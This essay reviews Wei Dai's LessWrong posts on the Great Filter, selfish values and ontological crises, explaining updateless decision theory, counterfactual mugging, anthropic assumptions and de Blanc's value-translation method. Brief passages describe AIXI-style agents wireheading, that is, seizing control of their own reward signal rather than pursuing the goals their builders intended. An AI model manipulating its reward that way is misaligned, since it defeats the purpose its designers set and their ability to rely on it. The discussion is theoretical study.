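# Wei Dai's LessWrong posts on anthropics, selfish values and ontological crises, 2010–2012

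## The three posts and the ideas they build on

Between 2010 and 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known until then mostly for his work in cryptography, published three short posts on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality with a strong interest in artificial intelligence. All three are about what happens to the things people care about when a better theory of decisions, or of the world, comes along. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (4 April 2010) disputes the common view that it would be bad news to learn that the main obstacle to a lasting civilization still lies ahead of us. *Where do selfish values come from?* (18 November 2011) asks how an agent could come to care about itself in particular. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (18 December 2012) asks what our values refer to if the world consists of particles, and selves and pains are not among its basic items.

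In 1998 Dai proposed b-money, a scheme for pseudonymous digital payments and contracts that the Bitcoin white paper later cited, and started the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Much of what he wrote there concerned anthropic reasoning, the study of what a person may conclude from the fact that she exists, and exists here and now. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* includes list posts such as "no need for anthropic reasoning" (2001) and "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" (2002). He began posting on LessWrong in 2009, and that August he sketched there what became updateless decision theory (UDT). The three posts rely on UDT to different degrees, and the third also takes its central term, "ontological crisis", from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc.

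### Utility functions and what they range over

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, which lets an agent rank outcomes and choose between gambles. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that option, then adds the results. Suppose a walker assigns 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 7 to a walk with one, and 0 to getting soaked. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6, and taking it has an expected utility of 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that decision theory recommends an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other option.

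That recipe leaves open what counts as an outcome, and much in Dai's posts depends on the answer. Outcomes could be sequences of the agent's own perceptions. The standard example is AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which no real computer could run. AIXI treats every program that might be generating its observations as a hypothesis, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward is a signal that arrives through an input channel, so AIXI's utility depends only on what it perceives.

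The other possibility is that outcomes are states of the world, whether or not the agent perceives them. A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* said he could care about how many ducks live on a pond near where he grew up, even though he cannot see it. If he only wanted to believe there were many ducks, he could "just drug" himself. A perception-based agent has no objection to doing that. Researchers use the term wireheading for an agent taking control of its own reward signal without changing the rest of the world.

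### Counterfactual mugging

UDT is easiest to understand through a puzzle that shows its purpose. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes an encounter with Omega, a stock character in such puzzles who predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and now asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are the kind of agent that pays on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so you cannot assume that another version of you is collecting the prize in a parallel universe.

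Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged from after the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing at all. An agent that updates on what it sees will therefore refuse. In a comment on his 2011 post, Dai spelled this out for a stripped-down relative of AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each side of the coin, at 50% each. Once someone tells it that the coin landed tails, it moves all its probability to the tails environment, where keeping the money is plainly better. (Whether the full AIXI would refuse is less clear. A commenter objected that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate observations, and nobody had said how one would explain Omega's offer to it in those terms.)

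An agent that refuses to pay after the toss would, if asked beforehand, have wanted to be one that pays. It therefore lacks reflective consistency, which means that an agent, judging by its own standards, would not want to replace its own way of deciding. An updating agent that foresaw the game would rewrite itself if it could. People have a milder version of the problem. Someone may plan to wait an extra week for $200 instead of $100 when both payments are a year off, then decide the wait isn't worthwhile when the $100 is nearly in hand. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, makes this comparison and adds that agents following either of the two leading decision theories refuse Omega once the coin has landed. An agent following evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the rest of the world, would commit to paying at any time before it learns the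 result. An agent following causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, would commit only before Omega has examined it, because afterwards nothing it does can change what Omega found. The entry also notes an anthropic exception, in which an agent that thinks it might be the simulation Omega is running to make the prediction can end up paying under either theory.

Nesov left open whether paying is right. One commenter in favour asked readers to picture the other branch, in which Omega says that it would have handed over $10,000 but foresaw a refusal; anyone hearing this would wish to have been a payer. Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If such beings are as common as Omega, a disposition to pay seems worse than a disposition to refuse. But this objection concerns which games you should expect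 to face. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. At Nesov's stakes, a refuser expects $10,000 × p and a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − p), so paying is the better policy as long as p is below about a third. The best policy therefore depends on the probabilities you start with, but No-mega gives you no reason to switch policies after seeing the coin.

### Updateless decision theory

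Under Dai's theory, an agent should choose, for all its copies at once, the policy that looks best before any observation is taken into account. Dai reaches this rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) by asking the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that knows its own source code. S has received an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. The world is a program that calls S as a subroutine, possibly in several places, so S's choice of output for X determines what happens everywhere the world runs S on X. One of those places may be inside a predictor that is working out what S would do. S therefore picks the output that makes the whole program run the way S prefers.

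Dai wrote the world of counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with Nesov's heads and tails swapped. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it finishes with $0 in the losing branch and $10,100 in the winning one, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it finishes with $100 in both. Paying therefore gains $4,950 on average, which matches Nesov's figure. Omega can be fallible, because Dai required only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. At these stakes, any increase above one percentage point is enough.

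Dai's second example shows that an "updateless" agent, despite its name, responds to evidence. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score rewards accurate probabilities. The agent picks one rule for the whole game, which assigns a forecast to every possible history of draws. The rule with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those that remain. After one red draw, the forecast falls from 5/10 to 4/9, just as it would for an agent that updates. The updateless agent differs from an ordinary updater only where its actions in one branch affect what happens in another.

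The first version had a flaw, which Dai repaired in February 2010, two months before the first of the three posts. LessWrong's entry illustrates it with an agent that sees a coin toss and must then name either $10 or $20. It gets the sum it names, but only if it would have named the same sum after the opposite toss. The original theory chose the best output for each input separately. An agent that happened to expect its counterpart to say $10 would say $10 too, and both would be stuck. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, chooses the entire mapping from inputs to outputs in one go, and always gets the $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the compact form. For every possible mapping f the agent computes

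EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it implements f. It does this before receiving any input. When an input arrives, it looks up what the best mapping prescribes and does that.

The quantity M is hard to calculate because the agent has to work out what follows from implementing f. This requires reasoning about the behaviour of programs, including programs that contain the agent, and the agent will often be unsure of purely mathematical facts. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the probabilities, and said that this was a placeholder. He has since grown less confident, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track."

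Puzzles about predictors such as Omega were only some of the problems that motivated UDT. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, from June 2012, includes Newcomb's problem (one such puzzle) and the prisoner's dilemma, but also the Sleeping Beauty problem, "indexical uncertainty in general" (uncertainty about who, where or when one is), quantum immortality, and the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. In the discussion below the list, Dai said that one of the posts he had linked dated from 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. He later called anthropic reasoning his original reason for thinking in the updateless direction.

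The Sleeping Beauty problem shows what Dai stood to gain from updateless reasoning. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once on heads and twice on tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable should she think tails? Philosophers have disagreed for decades, some saying 1/2 and others 2/3. An updateless Beauty can decide how to bet without settling the probability that *this* waking follows tails. Suppose that at every waking she may buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If the price is c, the policy of buying loses c on heads and gains 2 × (1 − c) on tails, since she buys twice, so it makes money on average when c is below 2/3. If the experimenters honour and charge for only one ticket per toss, the threshold drops to 1/2. This approach may dissolve the anthropic question or just leave it unanswered, and the post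 on the Great Filter depends heavily on the first reading.

The June 2012 list also includes the problem of designing an AIXI-style agent whose goals concern the world outside it and not merely the signals it receives. UDT's utility function is defined over histories of the world, so in a sense it meets this requirement by construction. But those histories are runs of programs, while people's preferences are about friends, ducks and money. In the 2009 post, Dai said that somebody would have to translate faithfully between the two, and he called this a "second major open problem," alongside mathematical uncertainty.

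### De Blanc's ontological crises

Peter de Blanc studied a version of the translation problem at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning in it. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent taught classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. It then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. Its new model may not mention atoms at all, so it is unclear what the agent should now try to do.

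AIXI avoids ontological crises because its goal concerns its inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds about their source. De Blanc considered this solution and rejected it because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is a proxy for those effects, one the agent may learn to manipulate.

De Blanc proposed instead to translate the goal. The programmers have written a utility function U that gives a number to each state of the old ontology, O₀. If one can find a map φ from each state of the new ontology, O₁, to a state of O₀, the agent can give each new state the utility of the corresponding old one. The translated function is U∘φ, which means "first apply φ, then U." De Blanc let φ be uncertain, so that a new state may correspond to one old state with 70% probability and to another with 30%. Its utility is then the average of the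 two old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Ideally the programmers would run this translation for a whole family of possible ontologies before switching the agent on.

Everything depends on where φ comes from. De Blanc wanted it to follow from the structure of the two models alone, whatever labels their states carry, and to be a perfect one-to-one match whenever the models have the same structure. He worked with simple models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the state produces a sensor reading. Along with φ he introduced a second map, which he wrote φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and he searched for the pair that does two jobs best:

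- Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, let the action play out there, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction.
- Both models should predict the same sensor readings for states that correspond.

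He measured mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P. It equals Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)), which is zero if the two are identical and grows large when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under P. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total divergence over all actions and all readings.

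De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that it stands in a row of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The intuitive answer is that it should still go to the right end. (De Blanc allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit," that it might stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.) His program started from random maps and improved them by small steps, a method known as hill-climbing, which can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. He ran it ten times and kept the best result:

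| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal survives, and the agent heads for the right end. But this is an easy case, because the agent's sensors single out the one cell it cares about, so any sensible map will find it. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give full value to the new second cell and about half value to the middle one, a preference nobody ever expressed. The fit between the models is also worse than it first looks, because five cells cannot map one-to-one onto four. De Blanc remarked that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is true for the two end cells, but by his own figures the new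 middle cell comes back to itself only 28% of the time and lands on one of its neighbours in most of the remaining cases.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, defined only for one class of models, and computationally intractable for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same, and he left continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. The move from atoms to quantum states, which he had used to introduce the problem, is far beyond what the method can handle. He ended by writing that people go through ontological crises too, and that anyone who wants to build agents that maximize human values might do well to find out how people reinterpret their own values.

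## Is it bad news if the Great Filter lies ahead of us?

As far as anyone can tell, no civilization has ever spread visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (1998) that this should change how people see their own future. He listed nine stages from dead matter to a colonized universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool users with big brains, our present state, and colonization itself. Because life on Earth has tended to fill every niche it could reach, Hanson expected some members of any advanced civilization to settle other stars, even if most preferred to stay at home. Yet among the billion trillion stars in our past universe, nobody seems to have done so. At least one of the steps must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called whatever blocks the path the Great Filter.

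We can estimate the rough size of the whole filter from the empty sky, so the larger the part behind us, the smaller the part ahead. If about 10²¹ star systems have produced no colonizers, the chance that any given system produces one is probably not much above 10⁻²¹. That chance is the product of the chance of getting as far as we have and the chance of getting from here to the stars. If the first is 10⁻²¹, the second could be close to 1. If life and intelligence arise more easily and the first is 10⁻¹⁵, the second cannot be much above one in a million. Hanson concluded that evidence of extraterrestrials would be "likely bad (though valuable) news," valuable because people who expect a filter ahead can take precautions, such as accepting somewhat slower growth to protect ecosystems or building sealed habitats where a few people might survive a disaster.

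We cannot tell how hard the past steps were from the fact that life on Earth completed them in time, because anyone able to ask about the filter must come from life that did. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the last two take 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence, and Mars is an obvious place to look for one.

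This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that Mars probes would find nothing. Dai opened *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* with a passage from Bostrom's 2008 essay *Where Are They?*, including the line "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." Bostrom thought extinct bacteria would be bad news, and something like a trilobite very bad news, because it would show that many more of the early steps are easy. Whether Mars ever had life is still unknown. NASA announced a potential biosignature in a Martian rock in September 2025. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample...* (2026) distinguishes this from a detection of life. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports that only samples returned to Earth can settle whether organic molecules found on Mars came from life or ordinary chemistry. NASA's shifting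 priorities have meanwhile made the future of the search uncertain, according to Grossman (2026), in *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars*.

### An argument that needs no fossils

Dai was also answering a newer argument for a late filter, which starts from the fact that we exist. There are two competing rules for reasoning from that fact. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people are created, two on heads and one on tails, and all you know is that you are one of the people created. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world in proportion to the number of observers in your situation it contains, so heads is twice as likely as tails. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in the actual world who belong to some chosen group, called the reference class. Heads and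 tails then stay equally likely, because a world gets no extra weight for containing more people.

Hanson had long preferred SIA, partly because it blocks the "doomsday argument." In a population that grows exponentially and then suddenly ends, most people live shortly before the end, so the doomsday argument concludes that we probably do too. SIA cancels this effect by giving extra weight to worlds with more people. But in *Very Bad News*, Hanson (2010) reported Katja Grace's discovery that SIA, combined with a Great Filter, also predicts doom.

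Grace's diagram shows three equally likely worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three planets reach it in the third. SIA therefore gives the third world a probability of 3/5, and with a realistic number of planets it would be close to certain. Hanson said he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was now far more eager to improve refuges. (A commenter replied that Bostrom and a co-author had largely dismissed the conclusion, because SIA taken all the way also implies that we live in a simulation.)

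### Two offers from Omega

Dai's answer begins with Omega, the predictor from counterfactual mugging. In the first scenario Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The toss can happen one minute from now or in five years. Your future self, one day before the five years are up, chooses between these times, and Omega acts on its prediction of that choice.

Today you should want the late toss, since it gives everyone five more years if the coin lands heads. Almost five years later, with everyone still alive, your future self may prefer the early toss, given what she knows by then. If the toss was early, it must have landed tails and the danger is over, whereas if it is late, there is an even chance that everyone dies tomorrow. But if she is the kind of person who reasons like this, Omega will have foreseen it and tossed the coin at the start, with an even chance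 of killing everyone then. Dai concluded that choosing the early toss is time-inconsistent, and that the future self should also choose the late one.

In the second scenario there is a button. A million years ago Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and tossed a coin. The outcomes are as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| You press | Earth ends right after you press | Nothing happens |
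| You refuse | Earth ended a million years ago | Nothing happens |

Let H be the value of the past million years and F the value of the future if Earth survives. Before the toss, pressing has an expected value of H + F/2 and refusing has an expected value of H/2 + F/2. Pressing is better by H/2 if history so far has been worth having, which Dai explicitly assumed. But refusing seems perfectly safe to the person looking at the button. Earth is still here, so if she is going to refuse, the coin must have landed tails.

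Dai considered the two problems structurally identical. In both, a choice that looks safe after the fact belongs to a policy that does worse overall, which is the similarity his argument needs. One commenter objected that you can commit yourself in advance in the first scenario but not in the second, because nobody was around a million years ago to do so. That difference matters only if the ability to commit makes the late choice right. Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, replied to a similar point from Hanson that the aim of theories like UDT is to decide well at any time without needing to commit first.

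Another commenter, alyssavance, argued that the second scenario contains no choice. If the coin landed heads and Omega is never wrong, our existence already shows that you will press. That is true, but the person at the button doesn't know that the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, that person could be someone who refuses or someone who presses.

Dai drew two conclusions from these scenarios. First, a rational agent offered the choice would take the late filter, so it makes no sense to regard a late filter as worse news than an early one. Second, people guided by subjective anticipation, the expectation of what "I" will experience next, would tend to choose the early filter, especially in the second scenario. He thought this explained why a late filter feels like bad news in real life. With a late filter, you must expect a higher chance of experiencing the end, whereas you will never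 experience an early filter.

A reader told Dai that the first conclusion didn't need Omega, because if two filters are equally likely to kill us, the early one wipes out human history as well as the future. Dai accepted this but said he also wanted the scenarios to explain the feeling.

### Why Dai still wanted to fight late filters

Dai endorsed Hanson's policy of guarding against future catastrophes, but for a different reason. Since a UDT agent chooses for all its copies at once, it must consider the effects of its choice in universes with early filters as well as in those with late ones. Protecting against late filters helps the universes that have them and wastes resources in the others. But copies of us are more common in universes with late filters, since more civilizations there get as far as we have, so the protection can be worthwhile overall.

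The following example uses invented numbers that do not come from Dai. Suppose the two worlds below are equally likely before anyone takes their own existence into account.

| | Early-filter world | Late-filter world |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that reach our stage | 10 | 1,000 |
| Civilizations that survive beyond it | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of survival from our stage | 100% | 1% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
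| Probability under SIA | about 1% | about 99% |

The late-filter world contains far more life than the early-filter world and just as many survivors. Dai had this comparison in mind when he wrote that, seen objectively, a universe with a late filter simply has a somewhat greater density of life. But a civilization at our stage has only a 1% chance of surviving in the late-filter world.

Now suppose that a safety project costs each civilization c and raises survival in the late-filter world from 1% to 2%. Survival is worth V. An updateless agent who wants the largest total adds up the effects over all civilizations:

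½ × (10V − 1,000c) + ½ × (−10c) = 5V − 505c.

This is positive if c is below about 0.0099V. A follower of SIA who considers only her own civilization sees a 99% chance that the project raises its chance of survival by one percentage point, so she gets the same threshold. A follower of SSA whose reference class is civilizations at our stage gives the late-filter world only a 50% chance, so her threshold is 0.005V. If c is 0.007V, only the first two agents would undertake the project.

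UDT and SIA agree here because both multiply a world's initial probability by the number of civilizations in our position. In UDT, however, the multiplication comes from the agent's values. An updateless agent who cared about the *average* outcome per civilization in each world would refuse to pay more than 0.005V, as a follower of SSA would. So Dai's approach avoids choosing between SSA and SIA only by making the answer depend on whether the agent cares about totals or averages. Dai partly acknowledged this by saying that the policy was justified "on utilitarian grounds."

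A commenter on the post challenged the weights, arguing that civilizations in early-filter worlds may go on to control a much larger share of the universe's resources, so perhaps each should count for more. In the example, this matters if the project uses resources from the long future rather than from present budgets. Only survivors then give anything up, and there are ten in the early-filter world and twenty in the late-filter world once the project works, so the late-filter world's lead in numbers shrinks from a hundredfold to twofold. The project would still be worthwhile if it took less than a third of each survivor's future resources.

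The same commenter also doubted that shelters would help. If they worked, some earlier civilization would presumably have built them and gone on to colonize space. This objection seems to me more damaging to Hanson's policy, because his example assumes that the project doubles the survival rate. That we see no civilizations that have colonized space is evidence that ordinary precautions fail.

 

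Roko, another commenter, questioned whether there are two kinds of worlds to act in. Logical facts about technology and evolution might imply that life arises easily and that almost no intelligent species can avoid a certain technological accident. Every universe would then have a late filter, and it would be unclear in what sense we also exist in universes with early ones. This is plausible, since how easily a self-copying molecule forms depends on chemistry, which as far as we know is the same everywhere. So the filter may well be in the same place everywhere too.

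An updateless agent that doesn't know which possibility is true can still assign probabilities to both, and the arithmetic above doesn't change. But Dai justified the policy by saying that it helps some real universes while making others worse off. If only one kind of universe exists, there is no such tradeoff, and the agent is giving weight to a world that was never possible. UDT's unsolved problem of mathematical uncertainty therefore applies here too.

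### What makes news bad

Most critics agreed that one should choose the late filter but denied that this implied anything about whether learning of one would be bad news. A commenter called FAWS compared the filters to coin tosses. Other things being equal, a late toss is better than an early one, but an early toss that definitely came up tails, the winning side, is better than a late toss that could go either way. Since we exist, we have already won any early toss.

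McAllister, who later wrote the compact statement of UDT, supplied a definition. Let X be everything you already know, including the fact that you have safely banked whatever good has happened so far. A piece of information N is bad news if

EU(N and X) < EU(X),

that is, if your expected utility is lower once you add N to what you know. Learning that a filter lies ahead fits this definition, at least for someone concerned with humanity's own prospects.

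Dai objected that, on such an account, it could be bad news to learn that you had made a good decision, and he asked why a rational agent would want a concept like that. FAWS answered that finding a brain tumour is bad news, even though it shows that going to the doctor was an excellent decision. An agent that confuses bad news with a bad decision might avoid the doctor to avoid the diagnosis. This answer is convincing, and it shows that "a late filter is not bad news" does not follow from "we would choose a late filter."

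McAllister's example was waking up to find that you had bought a lottery ticket while drunk, and won. Dai argued that even this was not good news, because your copies lost in the vast majority of branches of the universe, and he thought it irrational to stop caring about them once you knew you had won. But the commenter wnoise noted that an ordinary lottery may draw the same numbers in practically every branch that follows your decision, leaving hardly any losing copies. McAllister added that news can change what you believe about all the branches together, so even an agent who cares about every copy equally can have good news and bad news.

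The disagreement is mainly about whose utility counts, which the definition leaves open. In the numerical example, suppose you learn for certain that you are in the late-filter world. If you value all civilizations equally, the news is good, because the expected number that get as far as ours rises from 505 to 1,000 while the number of survivors stays at ten. If you care about your own civilization's survival, the news is bad, but how bad depends on the anthropic rule. Under SSA your chance of survival falls from 50.5% to 1%. Under SIA it falls only from about 2% to 1%, because you had already inferred from your existence that the filter was probably ahead. Someone who accepts Grace's argument therefore has less reason to fear the discovery of a Martian fossil than Bostrom did.

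A commenter offered a more familiar version. Nearly everyone carries a disease that, as far as doctors know, kills by age 20. You are 25 and believe you have escaped it. Then a scientist discovers it can kill as late as 30. The discovery is good news for people in general, who may live ten years longer than expected, but bad news for you.

Hanson made the same argument when he joined the discussion. He agreed that late filters are good from a "God-view," but thought the news was discouraging for people who already know they have passed all the earlier filters. When Dai asked whether it was rational to be discouraged, Hanson described himself as "stuck in ordinary decision theory, with less than universal values." He wanted information he could use to help himself and his descendants, given what he already knew. He considered it "not very relevant" what he might have wanted to commit to before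 the universe began.

Hanson's reply combines two positions that can come apart. One is that he updates on what he knows, and the other is that he cares about some people more than others. Somebody with Hanson's values could still press Omega's button, since refusing would have given her an even chance of never having lived. She could also go on calling a late filter bad news, because it lowers the chances of the people she cares about. Dai's scenarios are an argument against the first position only. (Whether caring mainly about oneself is a consistent position for an updateless agent is the question of his 2011 post.)

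Dai conceded the central point when another reader asked why an idealized agent would rate possibilities that it knows it cannot bring about. He replied that he should have tried to answer this before writing the post, and that without an answer his claim "may just reflect confusion about the purpose of calling something 'bad news'." He told Hanson that he "may very well be wrong," though he maintained that ordinary decision theory has obvious flaws. The commenter cousin_it suggested that hope evolved to make people work frantically when a lot depends on one uncertain event in the near future. If so, dreading a late filter is useful, because a late filter is the only kind anyone can still do something about.

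Dai still thought people could come to care less about what they themselves will experience. Roko had written, "We are who we are," and warned that a human who lost subjective anticipation might lose many of her preferences too. Dai answered that who we are is not fixed, because what people care about seems to depend on which arguments they hear, and in what order. He found it odd that an AI would close a security hole if it discovered that a certain message could enslave it, whereas some people, himself included, look for arguments that might change their values. He did not think looking for such arguments was irrational, but he could not explain it in terms of rationality either.

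## How could an agent be selfish?

Like Hanson, most people care more about themselves and their descendants than about strangers. In *Where do selfish values come from?* Dai asked how a decision-maker could acquire such values. Genes can build in a taste for sugar because sugar is the same for everyone. But Alice ends up caring more about herself than about anyone else, even though her genes can't build in a special concern for her, since no genome contains a description of the particular person who will grow from it.

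Values like these are indexical, meaning they refer to the valuer's own position. "My survival" refers to a different person's survival depending on who says it, just as "here" refers to a different place depending on where it is said.

### Three designs

Dai treated the puzzle as a programming problem and found three ways to build a selfish agent.

The first way to make an agent selfish is to compute utility from the agent's own perceptions, as AIXI does. Such an agent needs no description of itself, because its pleasure is whatever arrives through its input channel. One commenter thought this made selfishness "hardly a mystery," since you feel only your own pleasures and pains. Dai replied that this was his first design, but that it leads to problems he didn't know how to solve.

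The second way is to define a fixed utility function over states of the world that includes a detailed description of the agent. Programmers could do this for an AI, but humans are not born with such a description.

The third design also has a utility function over states of the world, but the function changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Eventually it cares only about itself, because nobody else shares its whole history.

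The first and third designs lack reflective consistency. Dai's evidence was that both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, the perception-based agent has nothing to gain by paying, and the agent with changing values no longer cares about its counterpart who saw heads and could have collected the prize.

A commenter objected that counterfactual mugging has no agreed right answer, so Dai offered a simpler case. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Suppose you have even odds of ending up as either. You can then expect 0.5 units if the chooser takes the pleasure for itself, and 1 unit if it gives the pleasure to the other copy. As an egoist, you hope the chooser will be generous. But the chooser is an egoist too, and it knows which copy it is, so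 it takes the one unit. So before the copying, you would want to become some other kind of agent.

The chooser could avoid the conflict by deciding as though it still didn't know which copy it was, but it would then give both copies' pleasure equal weight and so would no longer be selfish.

The third design produces the same conflict more gradually. In an invented example, eight agents are identical until they each make three yes-or-no observations and get a different series of answers. They all know that the agent who sees yes three times will then choose between keeping one unit of pleasure and giving one unit to each of the other seven. The table tracks that agent.

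| Observations so far | Agents it cares about | Value of keeping | Value of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, all eight want the chooser to give. When the time comes, the chooser keeps the unit.

### Freezing or rewinding

An AI of the third design would respond to this by saving a fixed copy of its current values, which would make it an agent of the second design. It judges its way of deciding by its current values, and its future self will serve those values badly if it stops sharing them. Dai thought it plausible that people began with the first or third design and have since changed themselves to the second.

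But people judge themselves using what Dai described as "something mysterious called 'normativity' or 'philosophy'," rather than a fixed decision theory, so they can reach conclusions that the AI never would. A person might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and that she should undo the change. In the example, undoing the effect of one observation would make her care about a second agent again, and undoing the effect of all three would make her care about all eight, so she would no longer be selfish.

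Dai also considered keeping an inconsistent way of deciding, because people value having one that isn't too alien. He did not choose among the three possibilities, and concluded only that selfishness "may offer just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism."

Reflective consistency cannot settle whether an agent should freeze its values or rewind them. An agent whose values are fixed at any row of the table has no reason, according to those values, to move to another row. Reflective consistency rules out only drift between rows, so something else must determine where the drift should stop.

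### Pointing, evolution and mistaken beliefs

Several readers thought the origin of selfishness was easier to explain than Dai had made it seem. One argued that a brain can simply refer to its owner, and compared this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where to find a piece of data. The same number leads to different data on another computer with different files, but it still works if you carry the whole computer into another room. Likewise, "the person this brain is in" refers to Alice in Alice's brain and to Bob in Bob's.

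This explains how a newborn could be selfish without a built-in description of herself, but it does not make her consistent. If someone copies Alice, each copy's pointer picks out a different person. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011, revised 2017), by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a similar example in which two nationalists can both believe "my country right or wrong" but want opposite things because they live in different countries.

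Alice could freeze her values by replacing the pointer with a detailed description of the person it picks out. This has the opposite drawback, because both copies would fit the description equally well. Dai made a related point about UDT in a later comment. If you copy a UDT agent, both copies care about copy 1 and copy 2 in the same proportions, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself. He said this left him unsure whether UDT was right to pay in counterfactual mugging. The second design is consistent, but it makes Alice devoted to a certain kind of person, which is not quite what people mean by selfishness.

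Another commenter argued from evolution that if a population of agents had random decision rules, and each could raise or lower its own or others' chances of survival, most survivors after a few generations would be agents that help themselves. Small groups whose members help one another might survive too, but they would tend to fall apart as members died or help went to the wrong agent. Dai replied that he already assumed evolution had made us selfish. He wanted to know what decision procedure it had given us, and what that implied about what our values are or should be.

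Evolution is unlikely to have selected among the three designs, because they behave alike in ordinary life and differ mainly when someone copies you or you face a predictor such as Omega. Similarly, Armstrong does not expect our intuitions to be good in cases of duplication and amnesia that our ancestors never faced.

A third suggestion was that people might not have selfish values, but a tacit and false belief that other people's experiences are less "real" than their own. If so, selfishness is an error about the world, and correcting it would look much like rewinding. The commenter who raised this possibility compared it to a machine that makes paperclips because it has never examined its belief that doing so maximizes staples. But it is hard to say what evidence would distinguish an altruist with such a false belief from an egoist. Neuroscience might reveal the belief, but the commenter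 thought that deciding which findings would support which description was partly a moral judgement.

One reader tried to defend the third design by giving the agent a fixed goal, "the welfare of whoever I turn out to be," and having it gradually learn from its observations who that is. The agent would then have no reason to make its current best guess permanent, and the reader thought this amounted to the second design. But the agent's preference would still change in the copying case. Before the copying, it gives each copy a 50% chance of being the one it cares about, so it wants the chooser to be generous. After learning that it is the chooser, it takes the one unit.

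### Armstrong's selfish copies

Armstrong's paper presents anthropic decision theory, which covers how copies should act when they care about one another to different degrees. The theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign, the agents' preferences, and the fact that identical agents will decide alike, so it doesn't need the probability of a situation given that you are in it. Armstrong describes it as the anthropic version of UDT.

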